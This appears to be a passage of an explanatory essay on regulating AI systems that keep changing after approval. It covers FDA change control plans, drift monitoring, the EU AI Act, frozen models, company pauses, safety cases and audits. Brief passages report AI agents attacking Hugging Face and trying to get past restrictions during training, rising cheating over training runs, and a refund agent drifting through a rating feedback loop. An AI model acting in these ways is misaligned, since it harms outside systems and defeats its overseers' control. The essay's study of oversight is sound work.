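In the United States, manufacturers of medical software normally need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets them instead submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make the planned changes without applying again.

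The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which the FDA's 2025 edition keeps:

- a description of each planned change, including how often it will happen and whether the software will make it automatically
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

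If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The guidance is not binding, but it is based on a law that is. A manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan will generally be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a maker wants to speed up an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. The plan allows this only if sensitivity (the share of real cases the system detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. The maker retrains the system, which becomes 20 per cent faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, and releases it without a new application. The plan sets conditions on two qualities that a speed target doesn't measure,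 whereas KernelBench set no such condition on memory use.

In another example, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker retrains it under a plan to reduce false alarms. The maker then finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The plan included no tests for prediction, so the maker needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability. This process depends on the maker noticing the ability and wanting to sell it, so an unplanned change that nobody noticed would not lead to an application.

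The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, but it regards them as more complex and suggests limiting the range of automatic changes. It recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. The parcel company's refund agent would be unlikely to qualify, because nobody could have listed in advance what it would learn from customers' ratings.

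Most AI devices have no such plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of 168 devices from 2024 had one, or 16.7 per cent. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The final guidance came out only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since. The number of devices has also grown. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, about 60 per cent of them since the start of 2023.

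### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve is a device that changed under a plan. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and tell it apart from more than 200 similar diseases. The first version used only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when those are missing.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

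| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified, of 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Correctly cleared, of 217 patients without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Under the plan, the new version had to be "non-inferior", which meant the data had to rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points on either measure. Sensitivity rose by an estimated 3.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1. Version 2 therefore passed easily, but the results don't show that it is better, because the interval includes zero.

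A margin of 10 points could permit a serious decline if each version were compared only with the one before. Suppose five successive updates each lost 4 points of sensitivity. Leaving sampling error aside, every update would pass, and sensitivity would fall from 41 to 21 per cent. If the manufacturer compared each version with the original, the third update would fail because the total loss would be 12 points. The FDA guidance recommends comparing every new version with both the original and the previous version, which makes it one of the few rules that directly address gradual drift.

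The comparison has limits. Some of the paper's authors work for Fibresolve's maker. Both versions were tested on the same patients, so the warning about reused tests applies here too if many more updates follow. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so they can show whether the software became worse, but not whether either version works well for patients and scanners in 2026.

### A decline that nobody has to report

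These comparisons take place when a manufacturer changes its device. If the device stays the same while its patients change, no update prompts a new test. Suppose a device's sensitivity slowly falls from 90 to 80 per cent. It now misses 200 of every 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 100, but a doctor who comes across one of these missed cases can't tell from it that the device has got worse, because the device has always missed some patients.

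The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices, but its public database contains reports of individual adverse events. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that gradual degradation is not a reportable event. According to an earlier review they cite, which covered 943 reports about AI devices, this reporting system is insufficient for assessing whether the devices are safe and effective. They also note that neither American nor European rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, or how large a decline is acceptable.

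AEGIS is software meant to fill this gap. In one test, it supervised a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version of the model detected 72.3 per cent of cases, which became the fixed reference. AEGIS would reject any update that detected less than 65 per cent and send any below 66 per cent to doctors for review. It was also meant to send them any update that fell more than 1.5 points below the reference.

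The researchers then mixed another hospital's data into the training data. The seventh update detected 70.2 per cent of cases, well above the minimum but 2.1 percentage points below the reference, and AEGIS sent it for review. It would have passed if the fixed minimum had been the only test. But AEGIS approved the eighth update, which detected only 69.7 per cent, so the protection depends heavily on how the software applies its rules.

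AEGIS also compares new patients' measurements with those of earlier patients, which can reveal a change before anyone knows the patients' outcomes. In a test on data from two hospitals, it always detected the difference with batches of at least 500 patients, and raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. But a sudden move to another hospital is easier to detect than a slow change within one. The method also can't detect a change in what the measurements mean, for instance if a new treatment keeps patients' temperatures normal while their infections get worse.

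### The EU's "substantial modification"

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems for a list of other uses, such as recruitment. The parcel company's scheduler would be on the list if it assigned work based on individual drivers' behaviour, but the refund agent probably would not. Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider or an outside body does the check.

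Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 says that changing the operating system or software architecture, for example, may affect compliance.

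Under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, included them in the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles the FDA's plans, but the Act gives much less detail about what the provider must write. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the range of permitted changes.

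Suppose the parcel company's documentation says that its scheduler "may revise its workflow in response to drivers' reports". Read broadly, this would permit the revision that sent a whole street's parcels to one hallway. But if the company had to list every permitted revision, the scheduler could learn very little. A workable compromise would be to permit any revision that keeps certain results within limits, such as the share of parcels that customers confirm they have received. The company would then have to measure those results, which would also let it catch slow drift.

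Without limits of this kind, the definition of a substantial modification is hard to apply to drift. A hundred small revisions may together make a system non-compliant even if none does so alone, and the provider usually decides whether a modification is substantial. Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. If the system modified itself while the customer was using it, the customer and the original provider could easily disagree about who had made the change.

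Article 15(4) comes closest to addressing the cause of drift. If a high-risk system keeps learning, its provider must eliminate feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce them as far as possible. The refund agent's ratings created such a loop. The Act would require a high-risk system with the same fault to have safeguards against it, such as leaving ratings out of the memory when the agent has just given the customer money. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. But neither duty sets a numerical limit that providers or inspectors could use to judge when a system has drifted too far.

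Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Makers of medical devices must also comply with a separate EU regulation, which has its own concept of a significant change and no equivalent of the FDA's plans. A change exempt under one law may therefore require a new assessment under the other. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost of these assessments often leads manufacturers to stop their models from learning once the devices are on sale. In December 2025, the European Commission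 proposed adding change plans to the regulation, and the proposal was still under negotiation in August 2026.

Freyer and colleagues, one of whom is from the device maker Philips, welcome the proposal but doubt that it goes far enough. A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee, so it does not suit a diagnostic model that learns continuously from new cases, or an agent that consults a medical research database to which others add papers every day. The researchers want regulators to define what evidence and monitoring a change outside the plan would need, and what should trigger a reassessment.

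### When is a modified model a new model?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which raise the question of when a modified model counts as a new one. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has studied how to answer this by measuring changes in behaviour. One approach compares the abilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to individual questions. The other estimates the change indirectly, from how much a developer did to alter the model.

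Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an overall score does not show. Suppose two versions of a system each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but only 65 questions are among the correct answers of both. The score is the same, although 15 answers have gone from right to wrong and another 15 from wrong to right.

As with Fibresolve, the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a regulator treated a model as new once 20 per cent of its answers had changed. If the regulator compared each version only with the previous one, a developer could change 5 per cent at a time and never reach the threshold. To prevent this, the regulator would have to compare each version with the one it had last assessed. Comparing models would also miss changes elsewhere in an agent, such as the drift through memory that Han and colleagues found.

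### Freezing the approved version

A regulator can avoid the problem of unplanned learning by forbidding it, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far done in its guidance. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish training before approval and do not change afterwards, and leaves models that keep learning in service for later. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* makes that paper the basis for formal rules.

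The first proposal followed in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares the industry for AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's medical device regulator explicitly bans devices from learning while in use and requires them to give the same result whenever they receive the same input. Manufacturers can still update their devices, but the regulator normally treats a new algorithm as a major change, which it must review. If the manufacturer has only added training data, the change is major if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from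 the last registered version. Otherwise, the manufacturer can handle the change alone.

Comparing each update with the last registered version guards well against drift, because small losses add up against the same baseline. But the significance test makes it easier to avoid review with weaker evidence. Suppose an update lowers a device's sensitivity from 90 to 88 per cent. If the manufacturer tests each version on 300 patients with the disease, the difference is well within what chance could produce, so the change counts as minor. With 10,000 patients per version, the same difference would be clearly significant and the regulator would have to review it. Fibresolve's plan had the opposite effect, because its maker had to rule out a large loss, which is harder to do with a small test.

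Freezing a model prevents it from gradually training itself into bad behaviour, but it also removes one way of adapting when conditions change. A frozen scheduler that mishandles hospital parcels, for example, would fail far more often once those parcels became common. A frozen system therefore still needs monitoring. EASA's framework includes performance monitoring, along with configuration control, which means keeping track of exactly which version is in use.

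For an agent, a freeze must cover more than the model. If the parcel company had frozen the model's parameters but let the agent keep adding to its memory, the refund agent could still have gone wrong in the same way. Freezing the memory, tools and workflow as well would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from learning anything useful.

### When AI companies pause themselves

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models face fewer binding rules than the maker of a lung scanner, and much of the restraint on them comes from their own policies.

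OpenAI has stopped work several times. In August 2026, about five weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it also tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to 28 August. In September it paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

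These pauses were too great a sacrifice to be a mere gesture, and they came faster than any regulator could have ordered them. However, OpenAI itself decided when to stop and what would justify starting again. The pauses also came after the company had discovered incidents. A slow increase in risky behaviour may not produce an incident until late, and the agents' attempts to get past restrictions had begun in May.

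In September OpenAI also proposed that developers should make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases, which come from safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, the main claim might be that the agents cannot harm outside systems. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that no agent can reach the internet and that staff will respond to an alert within ten minutes, each backed by test results. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest claim instead of judging the whole system at once.

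Requiring a safety case during training is a significant change from the usual definition, which concerns deployment. The July attack happened before release, so a safety case required of OpenAI only at release would have come too late. Safety cases at several points in a training run could also catch drift, if the evidence came from the current model and included a comparison with earlier ones. A safety case that reused the first month's test results would have missed the rise in cheating over OpenAI's training runs.

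OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy Californian and EU law. It covers released models and, for some risks, internal ones. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. These reviews would catch an obvious change in the model. But an agent that updates its memory after each of 100 tasks a day would make about 18,000 updates in six months, and OpenAI may have no way of knowing what a customer's agent has learned.

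A company can easily change a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on published roadmaps and risk reports, which can record a gradual decline in safety but do not oblige the company to stop.

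### Outside evaluators and audits

Outsiders can check whether a company follows its own policy. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside an AI developer. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Embedded evaluators are more likely to catch drift than those who visit occasionally. The investigators of the July attack had only six days. Evaluators who stayed for a year could run the same tests every month and compare the results with the first month's. They would need the right to choose their own tests, freedom to publish unfavourable findings, and access to models in training, which a company could withdraw if it had granted it voluntarily.

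Later that month, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

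Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legally required audit is harder to abandon than a pledge, but whether it catches drift depends on how often it happens and what the auditor compares. In the example of the agent that refuses fewer requests each day, a yearly audit would find a fall of about 36 points, long after the harm had begun. An auditor who checked only that the company had followed its written procedures might miss the fall. Audits would be more useful if they also examined the company's monthly results and confirmed that somebody had acted on them.

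### Should the rules be binding?

OpenAI now argues for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone. He calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and promises to support state laws until Congress acts. Competition strengthens this argument, because a developer that pauses alone bears all the disadvantage while its rivals carry on. Anthropic's revised policy makes the same concern explicit by tying a pause to the company's lead. A rule for everyone would remove much of that disadvantage.

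OpenAI has its own interest in national rules, since they would bind its competitors and a large company can afford the paperwork more easily than a small one. This interest is a reason to read the details of its proposals carefully, but it does not refute the argument about competition.

Supporters of self-regulation reply that companies can respond to a new danger faster than legislators can. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The history of medical AI regulation lends their argument some support. The FDA first proposed change plans for AI devices in a discussion paper in April 2019, Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance two years later. Over the same period, language models developed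 from curiosities into agents that can break into other companies' computers.

Badly designed rules can also make products worse. Freyer and colleagues report that European requirements have led manufacturers to delay or cancel medical devices and to consider leaving the market. A rule that makes every update expensive encourages a company to keep using an outdated model, which may become less accurate as patients change. This objection applies more strongly to repeated approvals than to monitoring, because monitoring does not stop a manufacturer from improving its product.

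A binding rule can still miss gradual drift. American law on medical devices, for example, does not require a slow decline in a device's accuracy to appear in the FDA's database as an adverse event. A voluntary evaluator that takes monthly measurements might notice such a decline sooner. Legislators could require companies to keep the approved version's test results, repeat the tests on the system in use at fixed intervals, and report any loss beyond a stated margin. For a self-evolving agent, the tests would have to include its current memory, tools and workflow. The company that runs the agent would often have to do the testing, because the model's developer has never seen those components.
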